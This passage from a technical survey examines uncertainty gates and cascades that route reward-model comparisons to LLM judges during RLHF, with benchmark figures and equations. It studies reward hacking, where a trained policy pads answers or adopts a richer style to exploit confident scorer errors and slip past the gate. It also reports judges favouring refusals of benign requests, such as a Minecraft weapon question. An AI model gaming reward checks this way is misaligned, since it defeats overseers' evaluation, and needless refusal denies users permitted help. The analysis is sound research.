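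SNGP therefore begins by bounding how much each layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes a way to estimate a layer's maximum magnification for every training batch with little compute. If the estimate exceeds a chosen bound, training scales down the layer's weights to meet the bound, a rule that *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) applies after every update. The bound also keeps different inputs apart, because each block of a modern network adds its output to its input. If the added part changes less than the input does, it can't cancel the difference between two inputs.

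In practice, this protection is often weak. *probly* (2026) uses a bound of 6 in its tests on images, although the guarantee requires a bound below 1. Xu and colleagues use a bound of 1 but apply it only to a linear layer in the last block of their network, so the earlier blocks can still map different texts to nearly the same place.

The next step replaces the network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose confidence in a prediction depends on how similar the new input is to the training inputs. Comparing every new pair with every training pair would be slow, so SNGP uses random features:

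$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh+b), \qquad g(h) = \phi(h)^\top \beta.$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ contain fixed random numbers, and $D$ is 4,096. Training adjusts only the weights $\beta$ (unrelated to the caution parameter above) and the network underneath. The product $\phi(h)^\top\phi(h')$ is close to 1 for two similar inputs and close to 0 for two distant ones, so the features preserve information about similarity. The output $g(h)$ estimates how much better the first answer is.

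After two rounds of training, Xu and colleagues freeze the network and pass the training data through it once more to compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\phi_i$ contains the features of training pair $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability that its first answer is better, and $\tau$ is 0.001. Each training pair adds evidence in the direction of its own features. For a new pair, the uncertainty is

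$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi},$$

with $\lambda = 10$, and the model's final output is $g/u$. Suppose the training data contain $n$ pairs that are practically identical to the new one and unlike everything else, and that the model puts each at 50%. Then $u$ is about 1.02 for $n = 1{,}000$, 1.18 for $n = 100$, 2.24 for $n = 10$ and 100 for $n = 0$. If the raw output $g$ is 3, which would mean a 95% preference, dividing by 2.24 reduces the preference to 79%, and dividing by 100 reduces it to 51%.

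*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes the variance in this method as proportional to the distance from the training data, but the variance also depends on the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$. A thousand identical training pairs with a prediction of 99% would leave $u$ at 1.42, higher than a hundred pairs at 50% would, because confident predictions only weakly constrain the output weights. So $u$ measures how firmly the training data determine the output, which is related to distance but not the same.

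SNGP needs one model and one forward pass, plus a multiplication by a matrix with about 17 million entries, which is small compared with a network of 8 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues' version was only 0.4 percentage points less accurate on RewardBench and 0.7 points less accurate on RM-Bench than the same reward model with an ordinary output layer. Its uncertainty was higher on both test sets than on the data it was trained on, and its accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. A later section covers the results of using this uncertainty as a gate during training.

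SNGP relies on a single solution, but two quite different networks can fit the training data equally well and disagree on other inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that SNGP misses this kind of epistemic uncertainty, which an ensemble can detect.

### Whether a single score can be uncertain

Xu and colleagues chose a pairwise reward model because they consider the uncertainty of single-answer scores ill-defined, since these scores have no fixed zero point. Even unlimited preference data can't distinguish $r(x,y)$ from $r(x,y)+s(x)$, where $s(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Suppose one member of an ensemble scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Both members prefer the first answer by the same margin, but the standard deviation for each answer is 3.5, so a gate that relied on it would wrongly treat the ensemble as unsure which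 answer is better.

The argument holds for raw scores, but not for scores centered within each prompt. If the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, each member's scores can be replaced by

$$r_k(x,y_i) - \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_k(x,y_j).$$

Any term $s(x)$ cancels. In the example, both members now score the answers 0.5 and −0.5, so their disagreement is zero. However, the uncertainty of an answer then depends partly on which other answers the policy generated. A gate that escalates pairs can avoid this by using the standard deviation of the score difference $r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)$ across the members.

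Centering scores during training is less reliable than subtracting the group's average, which works on any prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls that sum toward zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same kind of penalty and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. But the penalty acts only on training prompts, so the members' scores may drift apart again on new ones.

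Single models can have the same flaw. One design in *RewardUQ* represents each answer as a list of features $z$ and computes its uncertainty as $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, where the matrix $H$ is computed from the differences between the features of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Any part of $z$ that depends only on the prompt cancels in those differences, so more data can't reduce the uncertainty about it. That part is still present in the $z$ of a single answer, where it inflates the computed uncertainty. Replacing $z$ with $z_1 - z_2$, the difference between the features of two answers to the same prompt, removes it.

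Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, provide a practical test of the objection. They measure the uncertainty of single answers as

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where $e$ is the reward model's last internal representation of the prompt and answer, the sum covers every answer in the training data, and $b$ is a constant. They present $U$ as part of a bound on the distance between the estimated reward and the true one. Preference data alone can't justify such a bound, since they fit many "true" rewards that differ by $s(x)$. But $U$ also measures how unfamiliar an answer is, and that doesn't depend on where the scores have their zero.

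Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model and checked it against a 13-billion-parameter gold model. As the proxy's scores drifted away from the gold scores, $U$ rose on both of their datasets. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise consistently on one of the datasets, a set of summaries, and using five models did not help. In a separate experiment with human preference data, they lowered the rewards of uncertain answers. Evaluators preferred the policy trained with $U$ on 64% of the summaries and the policy trained with the small ensemble on 26%. Some of this advantage may come from model size, since the single reward model was larger than any member of the ensemble.

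The objection does not apply to a reward model trained on absolute ratings, because adding $s(x)$ would change the predicted ratings and make them fit the data worse. Xu and colleagues accept this exception but note that good ratings are scarcer than preferences. A judge could supply the ratings for a distilled reward model by grading each answer on a fixed scale.

The choice also affects how much compute is needed. Xu and colleagues run their pairwise model on every pair in both orders, which takes 12 forward passes for four answers and would take 4,032 for 64. An ensemble of five single-answer models would need 320 passes for 64 answers, so centered scores may be more practical for large groups.

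### When the reward model is confidently wrong

A gate based on uncertainty can't catch errors that the reward model makes confidently, and such errors are not rare. Xu and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter reward model that gets only 46.6% of the hard comparisons in RM-Bench right. Guessing would get about 50%, which suggests that the model consistently favors the richer style of the wrong answers.

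An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. To test whether they do, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data but often disagreed about the answers that optimization produced. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time.

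This diversity improved the results. When a single reward model picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time on average, according to a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% when five models with shared pretraining picked together, and to 90% when the five were pretrained separately.

But ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors. After training on an ensemble's scores, an assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In one summarization task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The ensemble's members all scored these changes as improvements, so their scores did not differ enough to signal a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain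 that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the training data.

Later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need and added alternatives. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers on a shared network. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a model to predict quantiles of the reward instead of a single score, and uses the resulting uncertainty in GRPO. *RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with dropout and a Bayesian output layer on RewardBench, and no method was best throughout. For the methods that keep the underlying network fixed,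 starting from a network already trained as a reward model made a large difference. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show which signal stays most reliable as a policy changes.

Distance-based signals address the cause that Eisenstein and colleagues identified, but they can miss errors in text that resembles the training data. The wrong sentence about Schrödinger's cat in RM-Bench differs from the correct one by a single word, so both are probably about equally close to the training data.

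*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that a limit on uncertainty also limits the error in the reward. This assumption fails when the reward model is confident but wrong. A hybrid that sends only uncertain samples to the judge can't measure how often this happens, because the judge never scores the confident ones. A developer can estimate the rate by also sending the judge a small random share of the confident samples.

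## Cascades tested on fixed sets of comparisons

Researchers testing a cascade on a fixed set of labeled comparisons can run both scorers on every pair, which is impractical in a training run. They can therefore count the errors a gate misses as well as the ones it catches. Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 did this for cascades of judges. None trained a policy on the verdicts, so their results show how well a gate sorts existing answers, but not how well it works once a policy adapts its answers to the gate.

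### A model that reflects only when unsure

CAMEL, a system built by Zhu and colleagues, uses one language model with 14 billion parameters as both the initial scorer and the judge. The model reads a question and two answers and outputs its verdict as a single token, "A" or "B". If the margin between the two is at least 5, that verdict stands. Otherwise, CAMEL escalates the pair by having the same model continue with a reflection and a second verdict, which replaces the first.

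One test question is "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" The model first favored an answer that refused to help, by a margin of only 0.13. Its reflection then identified the question as one about a video game, and the model switched to the answer that explains how to craft a sword.

Reflection is useless if the model always confirms its first verdict, so Zhu and colleagues include every training pair twice, once with "A" forced as the first verdict and once with "B". The model then writes the reflection and the final verdict, and receives a reward of +1 if the final verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. One of the two forced verdicts is always wrong, so the model can only do well if it learns to overturn some first verdicts.

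The table gives accuracy with the first verdict alone, with the gate, and with reflection on every pair. The recovered share is calculated from these three columns.

| Test set | First verdict | Gated | Always reflecting | Escalated share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 32.7% | 83% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 41.3% | 76% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 61% |
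| Average | 76.8% | 81.1% | 82.9% | 46.7% | 70% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 82.9% comes from the version that always reflects, not the gated one. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, the gate recovers far more of the advantage than random escalation would, but on JudgeBench it does no better than the roughly 69.4% that random escalation would have reached.

These recovered shares are approximate. The escalated shares come from a separate set of results in the same paper, in which the gated accuracies at the same threshold are 94.2%, 84.9% and 67.1%. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the two sets differ. In the second set, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 on JudgeBench increased the escalated share from 66% to 90% but lowered accuracy to 66.0%.

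The gated model generated an average of 298 tokens per pair on RewardBench, 505 on RM-Bench and 1,114 on JudgeBench. Dividing these averages by the share of pairs escalated on each benchmark gives roughly 900 to 1,700 tokens per reflection, so the savings come entirely from the pairs that skip reflection.

Zhu and colleagues also forced reflection on the pairs that the gate had let through. This corrected only 10 of 61 errors on RewardBench and 8 of 48 on JudgeBench, so escalating those pairs would have gained little. In one uncorrected case, a property owner asked how best to destroy an old building. The model scored a refusal higher by a margin of 5.62, and its output still favored the refusal after reflection. On RM-Bench, however, forced reflection corrected 385 of 877 confident errors, so the gate had missed many errors that reflection could have fixed.

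The evidence for forcing the first verdicts is weaker than Zhu and colleagues suggest when they call them crucial. A version trained without forced verdicts, on twice as many samples per pair, averaged 82.7% when it reflected on every pair, against 82.9% for CAMEL. Without any reflection, it averaged 79.2%, against CAMEL's 76.8%. Its single-token verdicts were right 83.5% of the time on RM-Bench, which beats the gated CAMEL with a tiny fraction of the compute, but only 62.9% of the time on JudgeBench. A developer should probably try to improve the low-compute scorer before adding a gate.

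### The price of a cautious gate

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, combined two modes in one model in much the same way, using versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In fast mode, the model answers "A" or "B" with its first token. In slow mode, the system appends the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model reasons in writing before it decides. Because the prompts differ by one token, slow mode can reuse almost all of the computation from fast mode's reading of the answers.

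The gate uses two measures of confidence. One is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts, $|P(\mathrm{A})-P(\mathrm{B})|$. The other looks at the rest of the vocabulary:

$$C^T = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t} -\log P(t),$$

where the sum covers the 20 most probable tokens other than "A" and "B". If those tokens have almost no probability, $C^T$ is high. If probability leaks to them, $C^T$ falls, which suggests that the model isn't ready to give either verdict. Wu and colleagues set each threshold to the measure's average on the training pairs that the fast mode got right. For the larger model, that is a gap of 0.642, or roughly 82% against 18%, and a $C^T$ of 15.1.

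According to the paper, slow reasoning starts only when both measures are below their thresholds. This rule should use slow reasoning no more often than a gate with only one of the measures and the same threshold. But in the paper's comparison, the combined gate saved fewer tokens than either measure alone on all three test sets. On RewardBench it saved 39%, while the probability gap alone saved 58% and $C^T$ alone saved 43%. Either the single-measure gates used different thresholds, or the system started slow reasoning whenever either measure was below its threshold.

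Whichever rule produced them, the results for the larger model were these:

| Test set | Fast | Slow | Hybrid | Tokens saved | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% | 98.9% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% | 92.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% | 90.3% |
| Average | 77.6% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 22.5% | 93.8% |

The hybrid keeps the full advantage of slow reasoning, but largely because it uses slow reasoning so often. Only 38.9% of the 14,632 test cases ended with the fast verdict. A fast verdict took 0.12 seconds and a slow one 27 seconds, but the hybrid reduced the average time per case only from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. On JudgeBench, the hybrid used slow reasoning for more than 90% of cases and beat slow reasoning alone by four verdicts out of 700.

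The gate is very good at detecting errors. Wu and colleagues counted 1,523 cases in which the fast verdict was wrong and the slow one right, and the gate escalated 1,459 of them, or 95.8%. It escalated 8,945 cases in total, and escalating the same number at random would have caught 61% of these errors. But only about one in six of the gate's escalations corrected an error.

A second table in the paper lists 1,803 correctable errors instead of 1,523, because its counts for RewardBench and JudgeBench are higher. The difference matters little for the gate's record, since the gate let only 214 fast errors through in total, correctable or not. By the higher count, it caught at least 88% of the correctable errors.

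Some of the wasted reasoning was on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. The gate escalated 97% of them, although the larger model was right 62.6% of the time in fast mode and 61.9% in slow mode. The smaller model did worse when it reasoned, falling from 63.6% to 58.0%. The low confidence was justified, since the model often didn't know the answer, but reasoning at length can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Jitkrittum and colleagues predicted this failure for gates that use only the cheap scorer's confidence.

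Slow reasoning also turned right verdicts into wrong ones. Of the 700 JudgeBench cases, both modes were right on 325, only the slow mode on 180, only the fast mode on 127, and neither on 68. Always using the slow mode therefore gets 505 right. A perfect gate, which would pick the right mode whenever either is right, would get 632, or 90.3%. Wu and colleagues attribute the 127 cases to overthinking and to reasoning that focuses on superficial features, and conclude that better gates are the main opportunity for improvement.

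That ceiling overstates what any real gate could achieve. A verdict has only two possible values, so if two models guess at random, at least one will be right on 75% of pairs. A gate could reach 75% on such pairs only if it had the answers in advance. Many of the 127 cases may be lucky guesses, particularly since the fast mode is right on only 65% of the test set.

The overlap between right and wrong verdicts looks quite different when the judge is a separate and much stronger model.

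### A cheap verdict in front of a stronger judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial service called JEV, which returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. Its verdicts cost $0.044 per thousand and took a median of 0.15 seconds. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting, which cost $12.18 per thousand and took 1.89 seconds. On the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors, while JEV was right on only 9 of the 24 pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. Because there were so few pairs that only JEV got right, the cascade loses little by accepting GPT-6's verdict on every pair it escalates.

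JEV judges each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the cascade averages the probabilities. If the more probable verdict has an average probability of at least 90%, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict. Li and colleagues set the threshold using 96 labeled pairs before they evaluated the cascade on other pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench.

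They later ran the cascade live on two new sets, PPE (pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer) and a part of JudgeBench with answers from Claude instead of GPT-4o. They chose new thresholds, 95% and 99%, using 100 labeled pairs for each set. The last column shows the cascade's cost as a share of the cost of using GPT-6 alone.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Fee |
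|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |

On the first JudgeBench set, the cascade recovered 94% of GPT-6's advantage while escalating 65% of the pairs, which is clearly better than random escalation. On the two new sets, it matched GPT-6 exactly but saved only a quarter of the fee overall. The savings were large only on RewardBench, where JEV alone already matched GPT-6.

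Even JEV's small gain over GPT-6 on RewardBench may be partly due to wrong labels. A member of the team checked disputed items from a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs without seeing the labels or the judges' outputs. Under the corrected verdicts, JEV scored three points below GPT-6.

JEV's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right when the wrong answer has the richer style. On the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, which are of this kind, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the two answers had the same style. Among pairs with a confidence between 90% and 95%, JEV was wrong on 26 of 151 hard comparisons but on only 7 of 136 with matching styles. A cascade with the 90% threshold would have been one percentage point less accurate than GPT-6 on the hard comparisons. Avoiding that loss would have required raising the threshold to 99% and escalating 76% of the hard comparisons.

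JEV also did poorly on a set of general responses that it had to check for false claims without any reference text. Its accuracy was 53.5%, its average confidence was 91%, and its AUROC was 0.498, which is chance level. GPT-5.4, a much more expensive model, did hardly better, with an accuracy of 56.0% and an average confidence of 96%. No threshold helps here, because the gate has neither a useful signal nor a good judge to send cases to.

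JEV differs from the reward models that developers use in training, but Li and colleagues also tested a cascade that paired one of those with GPT-6. They used Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, accepted its preference when the two scores differed by at least 4, and escalated the other pairs to GPT-6. If the scores followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a difference of at least 4 would mean at least a 98% probability that the higher-scored response is preferred. The cascade was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on RewardBench but 6.7 points less accurate on JudgeBench. Although it escalated two thirds of the JudgeBench pairs, the reward model was confidently wrong on too many of the remaining third. Li and colleagues ran this comparison after they knew the main results, so it is exploratory, but it is the most direct evidence in the four studies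 on pairing an ordinary reward model with a frontier judge.

### Choosing a threshold from labeled cases

How confident JEV must be before its verdict is safe to accept depends heavily on the data. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, the cascade had to escalate no cases on RewardBench, 11% on a set of factual answers with supporting evidence, and 90% on JudgeBench. A developer therefore has to choose the confidence threshold using labeled cases from the intended task, and it is easy to choose badly with a small sample.

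Li and colleagues' first rule was to take the loosest threshold at which the cascade scored no more than two points below the judge on the labeled pairs. This worked with GPT-6. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the rule gave a threshold of 70%, and the cascade scored 4.8 points below the judge on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labeled pairs came from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem.

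Their second rule accounts for sampling error by requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, to stay within two points. On the 100 labeled PPE pairs, a threshold of 90% lost exactly two points, which satisfied the first rule. The pessimistic estimate was 4.3 points, so the second rule raised the threshold to 95%. With about 100 labels, the second rule cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

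Jung and colleagues had earlier used the same idea to formally guarantee a level of agreement with people. The user picks a target, such as matching the human verdict at least 85% of the time when the cascade gives one, and a tolerated chance of missing that target, such as 10%. The method then chooses thresholds using a sample of labeled data. If this were repeated with many different samples, at most 10% of the resulting cascades would miss the target. The cascade can decline to give a verdict, so the guarantee is possible even with judges that often disagree with people.

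The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a better measure lets the cascade decide more cases. Jung and colleagues average over several prompts, each containing a few example verdicts from a different person, and call this method simulated annotators. For GPT-4 on one set of chatbot answers, it raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723 and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. When they replaced the example verdicts with coin flips, the AUROC was still 0.705 and the gap 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking several times with examples in the prompt, rather than from imitating real people.

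For a single judge, the threshold comes from the following procedure.

1. Collect a calibration set, a few hundred pairs with human verdicts, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 99.9%. Count the pairs above it and the verdicts among them that differ from the human ones.
3. Compute the highest true rate of disagreement that is still plausible given these counts.
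4. If that rate is within the target, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. At the first failure, go back to the last threshold that passed.

The third step uses the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If $n$ pairs are above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on $k$ of them, the plausible maximum is

$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\},$$

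where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure. Suppose the target is 85% agreement and $\delta$ is 10%. At some threshold, 200 pairs qualify and the judge disagrees on 20 of them, or 10%. The plausible maximum is about 13%, so the threshold passes. A looser threshold admits 300 pairs with 39 disagreements. The observed rate of 13% looks safe, but the plausible maximum is about 16%, so the procedure stops and keeps the stricter threshold.

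Testing many thresholds on the same data normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The procedure avoids this by testing them in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. It can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which has probability at most $\delta$.

For a cascade of three judges, Jung and colleagues repeat the procedure for each judge on the calibration pairs that the earlier judges left undecided, allowing each judge a failure probability of $\delta/3$. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it meets the target if all of them do. The chance that at least one judge misses the target is at most $3 \times \delta/3 = \delta$.

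The study tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test pairs. All judges used simulated annotators. The allowed chance of missing the target, $\delta$, was 10%, so at least 90% of the splits should have met it.

| Data | Target agreement | Pairs decided | Decided by the two cheaper judges | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
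| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 56.5% | 90.8% |
| Auto-J, a benchmark for judges | 80% | 42.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

The fourth column counts only the pairs the cascade decided. With a target of 80% on Chatbot Arena, the cascade decided 79% of the pairs, and the cheaper judges decided 88% of those. A version that prompted each judge only once met the same target at 21.5% of the cost of asking GPT-4 about every pair.

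The guarantee depends on the pessimistic step. On Chatbot Arena, Jung and colleagues also chose a threshold for GPT-4 from the observed disagreement rate alone. With that threshold, GPT-4 decided about as many pairs, 60.9%, but met the target in only 54% of the splits.

A hybrid reward can only partly use this method, because a training algorithm needs some reward for every sample, while an evaluation can leave a third of the pairs undecided. The developer could treat undecided pairs as ties, which would remove their influence on the update, or fall back on the reward model's score. The guarantee does not cover those fallback scores.

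### Why the guarantee lapses during training

The binomial formula assumes that the calibration pairs and the new pairs are random draws from the same source, because otherwise the rate of disagreement in one group isn't evidence of the rate in the other. To test the cascade on sources that differ somewhat, Jung and colleagues calibrated it on Chatbot Arena answers from some language models and tested it on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of the splits, but with a target of 85%, it decided 55% of the pairs instead of 63%.

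That test is encouraging for a developer who wants to evaluate a new model, but training a policy against the scorer causes a different kind of shift. The models in the test had not been trained against these judges, whereas a policy in training learns to write answers that the scorer overrates. The judge can correct only the rewards that the gate escalates, so the policy ends up writing more of the answers that the scorer overrates with confidence.

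The guarantee can fail when training changes the policy's answers. Suppose that 2% of the calibration pairs above the threshold contain a wrong answer with impressive padding, and that the scorer gets 90% of those pairs wrong but only 8% of the others. The overall rate of disagreement is 9.6%, within a limit of 15%. If training teaches the policy to pad its answers until such pairs make up 30% of the total, the rate rises to about 33%, even though the threshold and the scorer's confidence haven't changed.

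The scenario is hypothetical, but JEV did show this blind spot on RM-Bench. When its confidence was at least 90%, it erred on 1.5% of pairs whose correct answer had the richer style and 7.9% of pairs whose wrong answer did. A policy that learned to give weak answers a richer style would move its pairs from the first group into the second.

A developer could try to restore the guarantee by recalibrating at intervals on the current policy's answers. Each round needs fresh labels (Jung and colleagues used about 400 to 500 human verdicts per calibration) and adds a new chance of failure. With 20 rounds at a tolerated failure rate of 10% each, up to two thresholds would be bad on average. Keeping the total chance of failure at 10% would allow only 0.5% per round, which makes the thresholds stricter and sends more samples to the judge. Each new threshold is also valid only for the version of the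 policy that wrote the calibration answers, so the guarantee no longer holds after the next update.

Random audits, in which the judge also scores a small share of the accepted samples, are cheaper. The developer can apply the same binomial bound to the disagreements. If the judge disagrees on 20 of 200 audited samples, the true disagreement rate is probably below 13%, at least for the policy that wrote those samples. But the audit measures agreement with the judge, which reflects agreement with people only to the extent that the judge agrees with them on the kinds of answers the policy now writes.

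Jung and colleagues didn't test recalibration or audits on a policy in training, and the other three studies didn't train a policy either. Their results on fixed test sets therefore don't show whether either remedy could keep up with a policy as it changes.

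## Routing uncertain pairs to a judge during reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence on whether a gate helps a policy in training comes from Xu and colleagues' router (NeurIPS 2025). They tested the same reward model, gate and judge on fixed comparisons and then in training runs, each time against sending randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The gate clearly improved accuracy on the fixed comparisons, but the improvements in the trained policies were small enough that chance could explain them.

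### From six comparisons to four advantages

The reward model and the policy both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Xu and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset in which annotators chose the better answer and rated the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. Training gave more weight to pairs with stronger preferences and used every pair in both orders. The judge is DeepSeek-R1, with no fine-tuning for the task. The policy trains on 19,456 prompts from UltraFeedback, in 76 batches of 256, using each prompt once.

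For each prompt, the system goes through these steps:

1. The policy writes four answers, which form six pairs.
2. The reward model reads each pair in both orders. Each reading produces an estimated difference in quality and an uncertainty, which comes from SNGP.
3. The differences fill a matrix $P$, in which $P_{ij}$ is positive if answer $i$ looks better than answer $j$. The system replaces $P_{ij}$ with $(P_{ij}-P_{ji})/2$ and averages the two uncertainties, which cancels any bias of the reward model toward the answer it reads first.
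4. If a pair's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the judge compares the two answers. Its verdict sets $P_{ij}$ to 2 if answer $i$ wins, −2 if it loses and 0 for a tie, and $P_{ji}$ gets the opposite value.
5. The advantage of each answer is the average of its row, with $K=4$:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij}.$$

6. RLOO updates the policy with these advantages and a KL penalty.

The judge's instructions list six criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. They allow a tie only when the judge cannot tell which answer is better. The number of judge requests per batch equals the number of pairs sent to the judge, so it evidently reads each pair in only one order. Any bias toward the first or second answer therefore stays in the reward.

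### A graded score next to a fixed verdict

Suppose the reward model puts answer 1 above answer 2 by 0.4 and above answer 4 by 1.0, but below answer 3 by 0.2. The advantage of answer 1 is the average of 0.4, −0.2 and 1.0, which is 0.4. The gate sends the pair of answers 1 and 3 to the judge, which prefers answer 1. This changes the −0.2 to 2 and raises the advantage to 3.4/3, or about 1.13. The table shows the whole group, with the other differences chosen to be consistent with a single set of scores.

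| Answer | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Advantage | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| 2 | −0.4 | – | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | 1.2 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 | – | −0.93 | −0.93 |

Before the call to the judge, the update would have increased the probability of answer 3 the most. After the call, it increases the probability of answer 1 and leaves that of answer 3 almost unchanged, which is the intended correction if the judge is right.

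The size of the change is harder to justify. A difference of 0.2 from the reward model means a slight preference and a difference of 1.2 means a clear one, but a win from the judge always counts as 2, however narrow. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, yet Xu and colleagues' derivation of their method assumes a verdict close to certainty, which would require a larger number. A probability of 99% corresponds to 4.6 and would raise answer 1's advantage to 2.0. If the verdict reversed the sign of the reward model's difference and kept its size, the advantage would be only 0.53. The same answer wins in all three versions, so the number sets how much weight the judge's verdict gets. Xu and colleagues report no experiment with other values. A plot on their conference poster shows reward model differences from about −2 to 2, which suggests that every judged pair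 counts about as much as the reward model's strongest preferences.

Because RLOO doesn't rescale the advantages within a group, prompts with escalated pairs will tend to produce larger policy updates than prompts without them. GRPO would remove this imbalance, but it would also change the advantages of answers that weren't escalated. In the example, dividing by the standard deviation changes answer 4's advantage from −1.53 to −1.26 with no new information about answer 4, because the larger spread at the top of the group increases the standard deviation.

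Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, derive what a reward needs to avoid such distortions. If differences in reward are proportional to differences in true quality, a GRPO update has the same direction as one computed from true quality. A good reward model may come close to this, but a scorer that returns only 2, 0 or −2 for a pair can't. In a group that mixes the two, the same gap in quality can produce a reward difference of 0.3 or 2, depending on the scorer.

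*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) provides some evidence that graded rewards matter in practice. It describes safety training with GRPO that used a judge's probability as the reward. It reports that turning this probability into a yes-or-no verdict weakened the effect on the policy, and recommends keeping the probability.

This advice is hard to follow with a judge that reasons in writing, because the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the model outputs it. Wang and colleagues trained a model to grade single answers after written reasoning, and 88% of its verdict probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. For a judge like DeepSeek-R1, it seems more promising to get graded verdicts by asking how strong the preference is, or by asking several times and counting the votes.

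A developer could also avoid mixed groups by escalating whole prompts, so that either the reward model or the judge scores all six of a prompt's pairs. At the lowest threshold that Xu and colleagues used in training, their system averaged 1.1 judge calls per prompt. With the same number of calls, the judge could score every pair for about 18% of the prompts. Nobody seems to have compared these two ways of allocating judge calls.

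### Verdicts that contradict each other

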